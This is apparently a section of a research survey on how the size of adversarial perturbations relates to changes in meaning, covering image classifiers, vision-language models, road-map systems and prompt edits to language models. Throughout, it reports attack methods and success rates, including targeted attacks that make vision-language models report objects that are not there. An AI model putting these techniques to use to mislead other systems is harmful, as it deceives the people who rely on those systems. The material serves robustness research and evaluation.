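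This last result does not follow from the dilemma alone, which is only that a budget above ε* forces errors. In practice, the tendency to keep the same answer extended beyond the training budget. A model trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it was more vulnerable than the undefended model to invariance-based examples of that size.

Rounding is the clearest example of how one mechanism can cause both robustness and error. Jacobsen and colleagues consider a classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. If an attacker brightens a black pixel to 0.4 or darkens a white one to 0.6, rounding restores the original value. On a purely black-and-white digit, changing pixels by up to 0.4 therefore has no effect on the classifier's output. Rounding makes the model very robust, but it also erases a new grey stroke that a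 person could easily read.

Tramèr and colleagues explain that such models score well on ordinary tests because they use "overly robust" features, which predict the label in the dataset but do not determine it. For example, having many bright pixels does not make an MNIST digit an 8, but the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 and is hard to alter with small changes.

They make the point precisely with an artificial task. The true label is the sign of one input, which is +0.5 or −0.5. Another input is +1 or −1 and has the same sign in, say, 99% of the data. A classifier that uses only this second input is 99% accurate, and no ℓ∞ change below 1 can flip its answer. But changing the first input by just over 0.5 can flip the true label without changing the classifier's answer. The test data would not reveal the problem, because the two inputs rarely disagree in them.

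Adding such cases to the training data should therefore help. When the researchers added rotated and shifted digits to adversarial training, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained at large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

### How far this carries to photographs

The goldfinch example shows that equal ℓ2 changes can differ in meaning in photographs too, but its size of 19 is far above the usual budgets. If a pasted object differs from what it covers by 0.3 in every colour value, an ℓ2 budget of 19 allows a patch of about 37 by 37 pixels, while a budget of 3, a common choice for ImageNet, allows only about 6 by 6. Replacing most objects outright would therefore exceed a budget of 3, though a very small object could still disappear.

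An attacker can also change what an image shows without completely replacing the object. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, where images are much smaller, other researchers reliably misled people with changes of 25/255. Some CIFAR-10 defences aimed for robustness up to 32/255, which may already be too large a change.

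These examples make the trade-off plausible for photographs at large budgets, but they do not show that it causes many errors at the common budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues did not repeat their labelling study on photographs, and they expected the problem to become apparent only when models for photographs became much more robust.

### Unreadable images that keep their label

A model without robust training can also keep its answer under very large changes to the image. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual gradient attack. They repeatedly changed the image to lower the loss, which makes the model more confident in the original label, until the image was very different.

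The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and perturbation sizes from 8 to 80 on the 0-to-255 scale. At a size of 80, Inception-v3 still gave 91.7% of the images their original label under the best of four standard settings, and 99% after some tuning. The researchers describe these images as too blurred for anyone to extract useful information from them.

The effect was specific to the network whose gradients were used to make the images. Three other networks gave the original label to fewer than 1% of the images made for Inception-v3, and no network gave it to more than 4% of the images made for a different one. This suggests that the perturbation adds patterns that one network associates with the label. The certified digit model, by contrast, keeps its answer under every change within its limit.

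These images may not strictly be invariance-based examples, because the definition requires a new valid label. If people see only noise, the images belong to the garbage class instead, but Nie and colleagues did not ask people to label them. The results do show that a model's answer can stay the same across a large distance, even when little of the original picture seems to remain.

### Which changes people notice

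Budgets are supposed to keep changes invisible, so one possible remedy is to replace pixel norms with a distance that matches human vision. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested how poorly these norms match what people see. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could just see it. The analysis included the 42 people who passed all the attention checks.

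If some norm matched human vision, all just-noticeable changes to a picture would have the same size in that norm. The researchers tested this by comparing changes to the same number of values. On the cat, 288 scattered red values had to change by a median of 62 brightness levels before people noticed. Around the eyes, 37 levels were enough for 288 red values. Changing equal numbers of values by equal amounts gives the same size in every norm, so these two just-noticeable changes differ in size whichever norm is used.

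A larger change could also be harder to see. People noticed a change to a square in the middle of the panda picture at a median of 6 levels, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. The square probably stood out because of its edges.

Sen and colleagues also tested three alternatives to the norms, including SSIM, which measures image quality by comparing brightness, contrast and local structure. None of them fitted human perception. The ℓ3 norm, which attacks rarely use, came closest overall. Because the study used only three photographs, it gives stronger evidence that no measure it tested matches perception exactly than that ℓ3 is the best approximation.

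Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested how visible standard attacks are by asking 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. The participants detected over 80% of the attacks at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 and most of them at 4/255, but did poorly at 2/255 and 1/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that the smallest attacks pose a greater risk when a human operator might spot the larger ones.

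Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) obtained a much lower figure at 8/255 in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, where participants judged only 39% of the altered images to be different from the originals. The tasks may explain much of the gap. Laidlaw and colleagues showed each image for one second, whereas Redgrave and Czajka first showed people examples of perturbations and told them what to look for. The pictures matter too, as the panel of election experts accepted 16/255 as imperceptible on ballots. Whether people can see a perturbation of 8/255 therefore depends on the picture and on how carefully they look.

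### Distances built from neural networks

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed replacing the norms with LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network processes two images. It works as follows:

1. Pass both images through the same network and record the activations, the intermediate values that its layers compute.
2. Rescale the activations so that no layer dominates merely because it is larger.
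3. Take the ℓ2 distance between the two resulting lists of numbers.

A uniform shift in brightness can change pixel values a lot but hardly affect activations that respond to edges and textures. LPIPS would then be small, which is appropriate if the picture looks much the same.

To test LPIPS, the researchers collected about 14,000 judgements of image pairs. They used seven kinds of attack, including recolouring and slight spatial distortion, each at three limits. The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated with the share of people who saw a difference (r = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation). The ℓ2 norm correlated less closely than LPIPS, even when LPIPS used an untrained network.

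This correlation compares averages for whole groups of images, so it does not show how well LPIPS predicts what people see in a single picture. Results from the same study suggest some caution. Two of the attacks, PPGD and LPA, search for errors within a limit on LPIPS itself, and people noticed them at different rates:

| LPIPS limit | PPGD, noticed | LPA, noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% |
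| 0.5 | 9% | 27% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% |

The rates in each row would be equal if LPIPS matched human vision perfectly and both attacks used their full limits. PPGD may have used less of its limit. LPA may also have found changes that people see more easily than LPIPS predicts, since an attack can exploit errors in a neural distance much as it exploits errors in a classifier.

The choice of network matters for the same reason. Sen and colleagues had found that a network-based distance fitted human vision poorly, but they measured it in the last hidden layer of Inception-v3, the network they had attacked. On the macaw, just-noticeable PGD changes had a median distance of 13.6 in that layer, compared with 1.8 for equally noticeable red dots. PGD would be expected to move the last layer this far because it is designed to disturb the network's output. Laidlaw and colleagues obtained their best correlation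 using several layers of AlexNet, an older network.

LPIPS was also useful in training. Laidlaw and colleagues tested models on 100 ImageNet classes and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all five kinds of attack. A model trained on LPIPS-limited attacks was correct on 32.5% of the images, compared with 12.3% after ℓ2 training and 0.5% after ℓ∞ training. However, it was less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary model (72.6% against 89.1%), and LPA still reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

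### Visible changes that leave the label alone

Even a perfect measure of visibility would not solve the original problem, because it would measure whether people can see a change, not whether the change affects what the image shows. If a change is truly invisible, people will give both pictures the same label, so a model can safely keep its answer. But many visible changes are harmless too. A red umbrella that turns blue is still an umbrella, and a defense that covers only invisible changes would not protect a model against this one.

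Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, built two attacks from such changes. One recolours parts of a photograph, mostly objects that could plausibly have many colours, and the other adds texture from a picture of a different class. Neither attack limits the perturbation's size in any norm. Both made ResNet-50 give a wrong label that the researchers had chosen on at least about 98% of the images.

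To test whether the altered photographs looked natural, the researchers showed people an altered photograph and its original for three seconds and asked which was real. If people could not tell, they would choose the altered one half the time. They chose it 47.6% of the time for the most convincing version of the colour attack and 43.3% for the most convincing version of the texture attack, while other versions scored as low as 42.7% and 40.6%, respectively. Two attacks with small pixel changes scored 50.6% and 49.7%, so the large changes were slightly less convincing but still hard to identify.

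People in this test judged only which picture looked real. A recoloured photograph can look real and still differ visibly from the original. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people noticed a different recolouring attack 42% of the time at its middle setting. A picture that looks real may also need a new label, since a well-made pineapple edit could pass for a real photograph. Finding out whether a model's new answer is wrong still requires asking people what the altered picture shows.

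## Causing any error compared with causing a chosen error

The attacks by Bhattad and colleagues almost always produced the wrong label the researchers had chosen, but the perturbations' size was not limited. When the size is limited, choosing the error in advance can make an attack much harder. An attacker who accepts any error only has to cross the nearest decision boundary, while one who wants a particular error has to reach the region where the model gives that answer.

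### Two distances in a three-class model

A made-up linear model gives every picture three scores and answers with the highest. An attacker changes two input values of a dog picture by δ₁ and δ₂, and the scores become:

- dog: 10
- cat: 8 + 4δ₁
- lamp: 4.4 + 4δ₁ + 3δ₂

If any error will do, raising δ₁ to just over 0.5 is enough, because the model then predicts "cat". The ℓ2 size of this change is about 0.5.

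Getting the model to answer "lamp" takes a larger change. The score for "lamp" starts 5.6 below the score for "dog" and rises by at most √(4² + 3²) = 5 per unit of distance, so the two are equal at a distance of 5.6/5 = 1.12. But the change that achieves this, (0.896, 0.672), also raises the score for "cat" to 11.6, so the model answers "cat". For "lamp" to score higher than "cat" as well, δ₂ must exceed 1.2. The smallest change that meets both conditions is just beyond (0.5, 1.2), where all three scores are 10. Its size is 1.3, which is 2.6 times the size needed for any error. An attacker with a budget of 1 can therefore cause an error, but not the answer "lamp".

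An attack that makes the model wrongly label a picture "lamp" has also caused an error, so causing a chosen error never takes a smaller change than causing just any error. If both attacks search perfectly, then at every budget (the limit on the size of the change), the attack that needs a chosen error succeeds no more often than the one that accepts any error.

The easiest error to cause can be a class that scores below the runner-up. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, prove that in a linear model the nearest wrong class under ℓ2 is the one with the smallest ratio of score gap to the length of the gradient difference, which is the fastest rate at which a perturbation can close the gap. If the cat's score rose by only 1 per unit of δ₁, "cat" would be 2 units away, and "lamp" would be the nearest error at 1.12 despite its lower score.

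The ratio also helps in choosing target classes for attacks on deep networks. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Melamed and colleagues chose nine classes by the ratio instead. On the defended CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models they tested, their attack caused an error on every image where AutoAttack had, and on several more. In two of their ImageNet examples, the classes that worked had only the 18th and 52nd highest scores.

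This linear approximation is less reliable over longer distances. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) treats the boundary as flat for untargeted attacks but not for targeted ones, because the chosen class can be too far from the original image.

An attack can also be called "targeted" when only its search aims at a chosen class. Scionis and colleagues sometimes steer a minimum-norm attack towards a chosen class but accept any error it finds on the way, so the resulting distances are those needed to cause any error rather than the chosen one.

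### The same budgets with both aims

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, compared untargeted and targeted attacks on four vision-language models, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 of the brightness range (about 13/255, 26/255 and 51/255). They paired each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a randomly chosen partner. The untargeted attack was meant to change the meaning of the model's one-sentence description, and the targeted attack was meant to make the description match the partner photograph. They used a separate language model to judge the results.

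| Model | Any error, 0.05 | Any error, 0.20 | Chosen description, 0.05 | Chosen description, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 97.5% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The untargeted attack was already close to saturation at the smallest perturbation budget, while the targeted attack mostly failed even at the largest. Success at causing any error also did not predict success at causing a chosen one. At a budget of 0.05, Qwen and Phi were almost equally easy to disrupt, but Qwen produced the chosen description nearly five times as often as Phi.

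The size of the gap depends on the test. Any description with a different meaning counted as an untargeted success, which made that goal easy to meet. The targeted attack was harder because the pairs were random, so it might have to make the model describe a picture of a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp.

Some chosen outputs are much easier to obtain. *AdPO* (2025) reports attacks meant to make LLaVA 1.5, another vision-language model, include a fixed string in its answer. At 4/255, less than a third of the smallest budget in the table, the attacks succeeded every time against the undefended model. They ran for 10,000 steps, compared with 50 for Zini and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference. In similar tests, *Double Visual Defense* (2025) found that the attack worked on ordinary LLaVA at 4/255, but all the versions with adversarially trained image encoders resisted it.

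### Replacing what the model reports seeing

An attack that aims for a fixed string only has to produce it in one answer. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) has the harder goal of making the model report the attacker's chosen object instead of the real one, even when a user rephrases the question. The main tests used Qwen3-VL and 469 pairs of photographs, with each pair showing an original object, such as a dog, and a target object, such as a cat.

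They put several questions to the model about each altered photograph, each in a new conversation. A complete replacement required the model to do three things:

1. Name the target when asked for the main object.
2. Answer "yes" when asked whether the target was present.
3. Answer "no" when asked whether the original object was present.

All the answers also had to be valid language. Besides the answers, the model gave a one-sentence description, which did not need to mention the target because a reasonable description could leave it out.

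At 1/255 there were almost no complete replacements. The next table gives the results at larger budgets, along with the share of photographs for which the model confirmed that the target was present:

| ℓ∞ budget | Qwen3-VL, complete | Qwen3-VL, target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL, complete | Qwen2.5-VL, target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
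| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

At 16/255, complete replacement on Qwen3-VL reached 72%. Size therefore predicts the success of complete replacement well over the whole range tested, although the gains become smaller as size increases.

The gap between the columns comes from partial replacements, in which the model confirmed the target but failed one of the other two questions. These made up 42.4% of the Qwen3-VL results at 4/255. The model often merged the two pictures into one plausible scene. In one example, it described the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the original dog photograph. A plain success rate counts a partial replacement as a failure, even though the model's answer is wrong and partly what the attacker wanted.

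Zhang and colleagues also tested two other attacks on Qwen3-VL. The first optimised the words of the model's answer to a single question. Its rate of complete replacement stayed near 24% from 4/255 to 16/255, mainly because the model's answers still mentioned the original object. The second, a targeted version of PA-Attack, a method originally designed to disrupt how a model interprets an image, never achieved a complete replacement. At 16/255, the model's answers denied that the original object was present in 31% of the photographs but named the target in fewer than 1%. A budget large enough to erase one object may therefore be too small to insert another, and vice versa.

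These results also help explain the low targeted success rates that Zini and colleagues found. On Qwen2.5-VL, their attack succeeded 25.0% of the time with a budget of 51/255, whereas Zhang and colleagues achieved 66.1% at 8/255, in a test that also included a question about the original object. The two studies used different sizes of the model and different photographs, but such a large difference suggests that the earlier result was limited more by the attack than by the model. The newer attack's result at 8/255 is not the limit either, since one variant of it reached 50.1% on Qwen3-VL at 4/255.

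Attacks on videos needed even smaller changes. Complete replacement succeeded on 35.9% of 128 pairs of five-second clips at 1/255, which lets each value change by only one brightness level. The reason is unclear. The videos came from a different dataset, and varying the number of frames per clip from 4 to 20 made little difference to the success rate at 2/255.

The attacker had full access to the model and made each perturbation for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the perturbations worked on other models or survived compression or rescaling. They saved the altered images without loss, at a resolution the model would not change, and the video attack required the model to sample exactly the altered frames. The budgets therefore measure how small a perturbation can be under ideal conditions, and a practical attack would probably need a larger one.

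The evidence also covers only two related models. On LLaVA 1.5, the search did not converge within its 500 steps, so the study has no result for that model. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged all the answers, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

### Removing and inserting road boundaries

The difference between erasing and inserting also appears in systems that map roads. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) attacked MapTR, which turns images from six car cameras into a map of the road. They tried to erase road boundaries from the map and, in a separate attack, to add a false boundary at a chosen position.

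They tested four budgets on three scenes. The table also shows the typical change per pixel value, calculated from the image-quality scores that Wang and colleagues report:

| Latent budget | Boundaries removed | Typical pixel change | Boundaries added | Typical pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 45.5% | 2/255 | 12.5% | 3/255 |
| 0.3 | 59.1% | 5/255 | 29.2% | 8/255 |
| 0.5 | 54.5% | 8/255 | 45.8% | 12/255 |
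| 1.0 | 77.3% | 18/255 | 41.7% | 24/255 |

The removal rate rose to 77.3% as the budget grew, apart from a small dip, while the insertion rate levelled off near 46%. The insertion attack also changed the pixels more at every budget.

These budgets limit how much the attack can change each number in a picture's latent code, a shorter list of numbers that an image generator can turn back into a picture. Changing one of these numbers can affect many pixels. The effect also depends on the picture and the generator, so no fixed rule converts a latent budget of 0.5 into a pixel budget. In the table, 0.5 corresponds to a typical pixel change of 8/255 in one column and 12/255 in the other. These figures are averages, and some pixels may have changed far more, so they are not comparable with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

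Three scenes are also too few to establish the shape of either curve. The percentages are consistent with totals of 22 boundaries in the removal test and 24 in the insertion test, in which case the drop in insertion from 45.8% to 41.7% was a single boundary. In a larger test with 100 scenes at a budget of 0.5, removal was similar, at 57.7%, but insertion was only 20.9%, less than half the three-scene figure.

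The larger test included an ordinary PGD attack with an ℓ∞ pixel budget of 0.1 (about 26/255), which allows a fair comparison between removing boundaries and adding false ones. PGD removed 72.0% of the boundaries, but when it was used to add false ones, the total number of detected boundaries fell by 20%.

An insertion has to satisfy more conditions than a removal. A boundary disappears from the map whenever the model's confidence in it falls below a threshold. To add one, the attack must raise the model's confidence in a line of the right type at the chosen location. The measure may also exaggerate the difference, because it counts the net change in the number of boundaries. Because the insertion attack tries to suppress competing detections too, a false boundary can replace a real one and leave the total unchanged.

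The appearance of the change also affects the result. When Wang and colleagues guided the generator towards shadows on the road, insertion in the three scenes rose from 45.8% to 58.3% at a budget of 0.5, while the typical pixel change stayed almost the same. In the 100 scenes the improvement was smaller, from 1.88 to 2.10 added boundaries per scene. Shadows may help because they form lines on the road that resemble boundaries.

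### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

Some attackers also need part of the output to stay the same. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used perturbations of 8/255 to reverse models' confidence without changing any answers. An ordinary success rate, which counts changed answers, would have been zero, but a filter that rejected low-confidence answers then accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously caught.

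*ADVEDM* (2025) applies a similar constraint to the objects in a scene. One attack makes a vision-language model overlook a single object, and the other makes it report an object that is not there. Both are meant to preserve how the model interprets the rest of the scene. The researchers wanted this precision because a robot or car that misreads the whole scene may stop with an error, whereas one that misses a single object may continue and act wrongly.

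The paper tests five models on 1,000 photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It gives this as an ℓ2 limit, but changing a single value by eight brightness levels would use up an ℓ2 limit of that size, so the limit is presumably ℓ∞. Preservation is the share of objects in the original description that remain in the new one.

| Attack | Success on the chosen object | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
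| PGD | 73.9% | 19.2% |
| MF-it | 83.1% | 14.8% |
| MF-ii | 85.2% | 11.3% |
| *ADVEDM*, removal | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| *ADVEDM*, addition | 70.2% | 71.6% |

The first three are existing attacks that disturb the whole image. MF-ii has the highest success rate but preserves the fewest objects, only about one in nine. Adding an object was only slightly harder than removing one, unlike with the road maps, perhaps because the model only had to mention the object.

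The preservation figures probably understate the precision of the removal attack, because the published formula counts every object in the original description, including the one the attack is supposed to remove. If the description has three objects, a perfect removal would score only 67%.

In a separate test on 100 photographs, the researchers varied the budget. Both attacks were weak at 4/255, and success on the chosen object grew with the budget. But preservation dropped significantly at budgets of about 12/255 and above, which made larger changes less suitable for causing only the chosen error. They therefore chose 8/255.

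This is consistent with the rule that a larger budget cannot weaken a perfect attack, because *ADVEDM* optimises a weighted sum of several goals, and a larger budget can improve the sum while making one part worse. A large budget doesn't always damage the other objects. In another test, the researchers used several substitute models to make perturbations at 16/255 and tried them on three older commercial systems, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Removal succeeded 57.7% of the time, and preservation of the other objects was 70.0%.

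### Does a larger budget hide an object better?

Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, used a similar attack to protect privacy. It hides a chosen region of a photograph from a vision-language model while trying to keep the rest of the picture usable. They conclude that their results do not necessarily show detection falling as the budget grows. The table gives the share of hidden objects that two models still detected, and the similarity between the captions for the original and altered photographs, where 1 is the maximum:

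| ℓ∞ limit | BLIP2-T5, detected | BLIP2-T5, similarity | Instruct-BLIP, detected | Instruct-BLIP, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.274 | 39.6% | 0.293 |
| 51/255 | 12.2% | 0.178 | 7.9% | 0.180 |
| None | 6.1% | 0.302 | 10.5% | 0.302 |

Detection falls sharply on both models when the limit rises from 20/255 to 51/255. When the limit is removed, detection falls again on BLIP2-T5 but rises slightly on Instruct-BLIP, from 7.9% to 10.5%. Removing a limit cannot weaken an attack that always finds the best perturbation, so this rise must come from the search.

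The design cannot show that size and detection are unrelated. It has only three settings, and the last has no limit, so it does not correspond to any particular size. The attack also stops as soon as the model no longer detects the object, when the perturbation may still be well below the limit. On both models, the altered photographs looked closer to the originals with no limit than with a limit of 51/255, which suggests that the order of the limits did not match the order of the actual changes. Recording the size of each final perturbation and running the attack for the same number of steps at many limits would test the relation directly.

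## Edit size and meaning in prompts to language models

A pixel can change by 1/255 of its range, but a word either stays the same or becomes a different word. Text therefore has no natural counterpart to the pixel norms, and researchers usually measure changes to a prompt with edit distance or embedding distance.

### Two distances and one pair of edits

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The edits can be to characters, words or tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model takes as input). Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text gives a score between 0 and 1.

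A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and separate encoder models convert a whole sentence into a single embedding. The embedding distance between two texts is either the Euclidean distance between their embeddings or the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the Euclidean distance is about 1.4 and the cosine distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04.

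Suppose a user gives a model the list 3, 8, 5 and one of these instructions:

| Instruction | Characters edited | Words changed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the max value in the list. | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Retrun the max value in the list. | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Return the min value in the list. | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The typo "Retrun" and the switch between "max" and "min" each change 2 of the prompt's 33 characters and one of its seven words, but the model should ignore the typo and follow the new instruction. The typo may even be the larger edit when measured in tokens, because a model is likely to split "Retrun" into several. Embeddings may not help much either, since "max" and "min" occur in similar sentences and such words often have similar embeddings. Any limit on edit distance that allows the typo also allows the reversal, whether the prompt asks for code or tells a robot which way to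 turn.

### Coding problems with words deleted or reversed

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested how models respond to both kinds of edit. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming where each problem comes with automatic tests, and edited the descriptions in up to ten cumulative steps. There were three kinds of edit:

- Deletion removed another 10% of the text at each step.
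- Jargon replaced one ordinary word at each step with an obscure technical term.
- A flip replaced one word that the task depended on, such as "max" with "min".

Each prompt also named the function that the model had to write, using either the original name, which usually describes the task, or the neutral name "solved".

Six models wrote 11,853 programs. Three were standard models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three were reasoning models (o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The reasoning models received only the jargon and flip prompts with the neutral name, to limit costs.

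A program passed if it satisfied the tests for the original problem, so a pass means the model still solved that problem. This is correct after a harmless edit but wrong after a flip that changes the task.

| Edit | Passed, original name | Passed, neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Flip | 46% | 34% |

The largest edits had the least effect. When 90% of the description was deleted but the function name was intact, about 85% of the programs still passed, close to the rate for unedited problems. After flips, only 54% of the outputs changed enough to fail the old tests.

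The function name explains part of this. A name such as "countSegments" reveals much of the task, and a model trained on the published problem may be able to solve it from the name alone. Masking the name lowered pass rates by 10 to 21 points, depending on the kind of edit. With the name masked, deletion still had little effect at first, and the pass rate collapsed only when at least 80% of the words were gone. Edit distance doesn't measure how much of the lost information the model can recover from the remaining text.

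The first jargon word lowered the pass rate by 25 to 35 points, but later ones made much less difference. One problem was to count the segments of "non-space characters" in a string, and the edits changed "characters" to "scalars", "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and finally "morphemes". All six models kept splitting the string at its spaces. This may be sensible, because it is unclear what a non-space phoneme in a string would be.

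The reasoning models did not adapt more often than the standard models. They kept the old solution 4 percentage points more often after jargon edits, and the difference after flips could be due to chance. Their written reasoning also predicted their code poorly. More than half of the explanations that changed by a cosine distance of 0.30 or more still came with a program that passed the original tests.

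### How far to trust the link with edit size

Ismailov and Asanova also used Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, to compare edits that models adapted to with edits after which they kept the old solution. Under deletion, d was about 0.30 for edit distance and similar measures of lost text. If both groups follow a bell curve, a random edit from the group with the higher average is larger than one from the other group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no link.

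The best predictor for jargon was a composite score of semantic change, which combines embedding distances with measures of overlap and contradiction. Its d was −0.61. Ismailov and Asanova interpret this to mean that the models adapted less after larger shifts because they ignored terms that were too obscure. The same score had a d of −0.40 for flips.

The direction of these links is uncertain because the paper uses two opposite sign conventions. A footnote defines d as positive when a feature is larger in cases where the model adapts, and the discussion follows this definition. The chart's caption instead says that positive values go with the model keeping the old solution. The deletion results favour the footnote, since pass rates eventually fell as more text was deleted. The jargon results give no similar support, because pass rates did not rise as the number of replacements increased.

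The grading also makes the 54% figure hard to interpret. A program that fails the original tests may solve the new problem, or it may contain a bug. About 8% to 15% of the programs failed even without an edit. Conversely, some edited problems may still have the old solution. The figure pools prompts from different steps, so many of them contain several flips. By the tenth step, most of the standard models passed less than 30% of the time.

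Claude Sonnet 4, one of the tested models, wrote the jargon and flip edits. It was instructed to change exactly one word in a subtle way so that the old solution would fail, but the grading did not include a check that each edit achieved this. Because the edits were meant to be subtle, they are likely to be harder to notice than ordinary changes in wording.

The deletions are also described inconsistently. Removing 10% of the original text at each step would leave 10% after nine steps, but the methods section describes removing 10% of the remaining text, which would leave about 35% after ten steps. The main contrast doesn't depend on this detail, since even a 65% deletion is a far larger edit than a one-word flip.

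### Edits that should change nothing

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested only edits that preserve the correct answer, so any fall in accuracy means the model made more errors. It edited the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways. Word-level edits include typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends of the prompt, five characters at each end by default. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases, and paraphrasing rewrites the question.

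To check that the questions still had the same answers, the researchers had GPT-5 review 2,400 of the riskiest edits, and it found a problem in five. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and mostly agreed with GPT-5.

The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
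|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A paraphrase can replace most of the words in a question, but paraphrases did not lower Llama 3.1 8B's score on average, whereas a few characters of padding lowered it by 21.6 points. GPT-5's score fell more with paraphrases than with padding. Edit distance is the same for both models, so it cannot explain this reversal.

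Paraphrases may have hurt performance so little partly because GPT-4o wrote them, and its standard phrasing may have made some questions easier. The word-level figures, by contrast, come from fairly heavy edits, since the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo.

Within one kind of edit, size can predict the effect better. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of edits on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, more typos meant lower accuracy almost throughout. Extra spaces and line breaks had little effect even in larger numbers, while quotation marks caused sharper drops at high counts. The effects of combined edits were harder to predict. On Qwen3-8B, some pairs of edits lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, and reversing the order of a pair could give a very different result.

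The same rewordings also changed some older models' outputs more than others'. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) measured the cosine distance between a model's outputs for prompts with the same meaning. The average ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.65 for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

### Does embedding distance predict better than edit distance?

Embedding distance is meant to reflect meaning, which is a reason to expect it to be the better predictor. In *Brittlebench*, an encoder gave the original and edited prompts an average cosine similarity of 0.962, or a distance of about 0.04, excluding paraphrases. The edits were therefore small on average by this measure, yet some of them lowered models' accuracy by many points. The average doesn't show whether the more distant edits did more harm.

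Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, tested whether the size of an individual edit predicts its effect. They wrote messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, selected 200, and made 50 variants of each by replacing one token with another that had a similar embedding. For every pair of prompts from the same message, they compared the distance between the prompts with the change in the model's next-token probabilities. They used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2-small.

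They also built a distance from the model itself, which works as follows:

1. Treat the two prompts as points in the space of embeddings and draw a straight line between them.
2. At a point on the line, calculate how a small step along it would change the probability p of each possible next token.
3. Square each change, divide it by p, add the results and take the square root.
4. Repeat this at six points along the line and combine the results into one length.

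This is related to the first-order rule for images. Step 3 uses the Fisher metric, a standard way to measure small changes in probabilities.

The table gives the average rank correlation between each distance and the change in the output. A value of 1 means the pairs have the same order by distance as by effect, and 0 means no relation.

| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, embeddings | 0.21 | 0.15 |
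| Cosine, embeddings | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher, at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher, average of both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher, along the line | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Embedding distance is a weak predictor of an edit's effect here, and edit distance in tokens is a worse one. Each variant differs from the original message by exactly one token, so edit distance cannot rank the variants. For these pairs of original and variant alone, the Euclidean distance between embeddings had a correlation with the effect of 0.21 on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06 on GPT-2-small.

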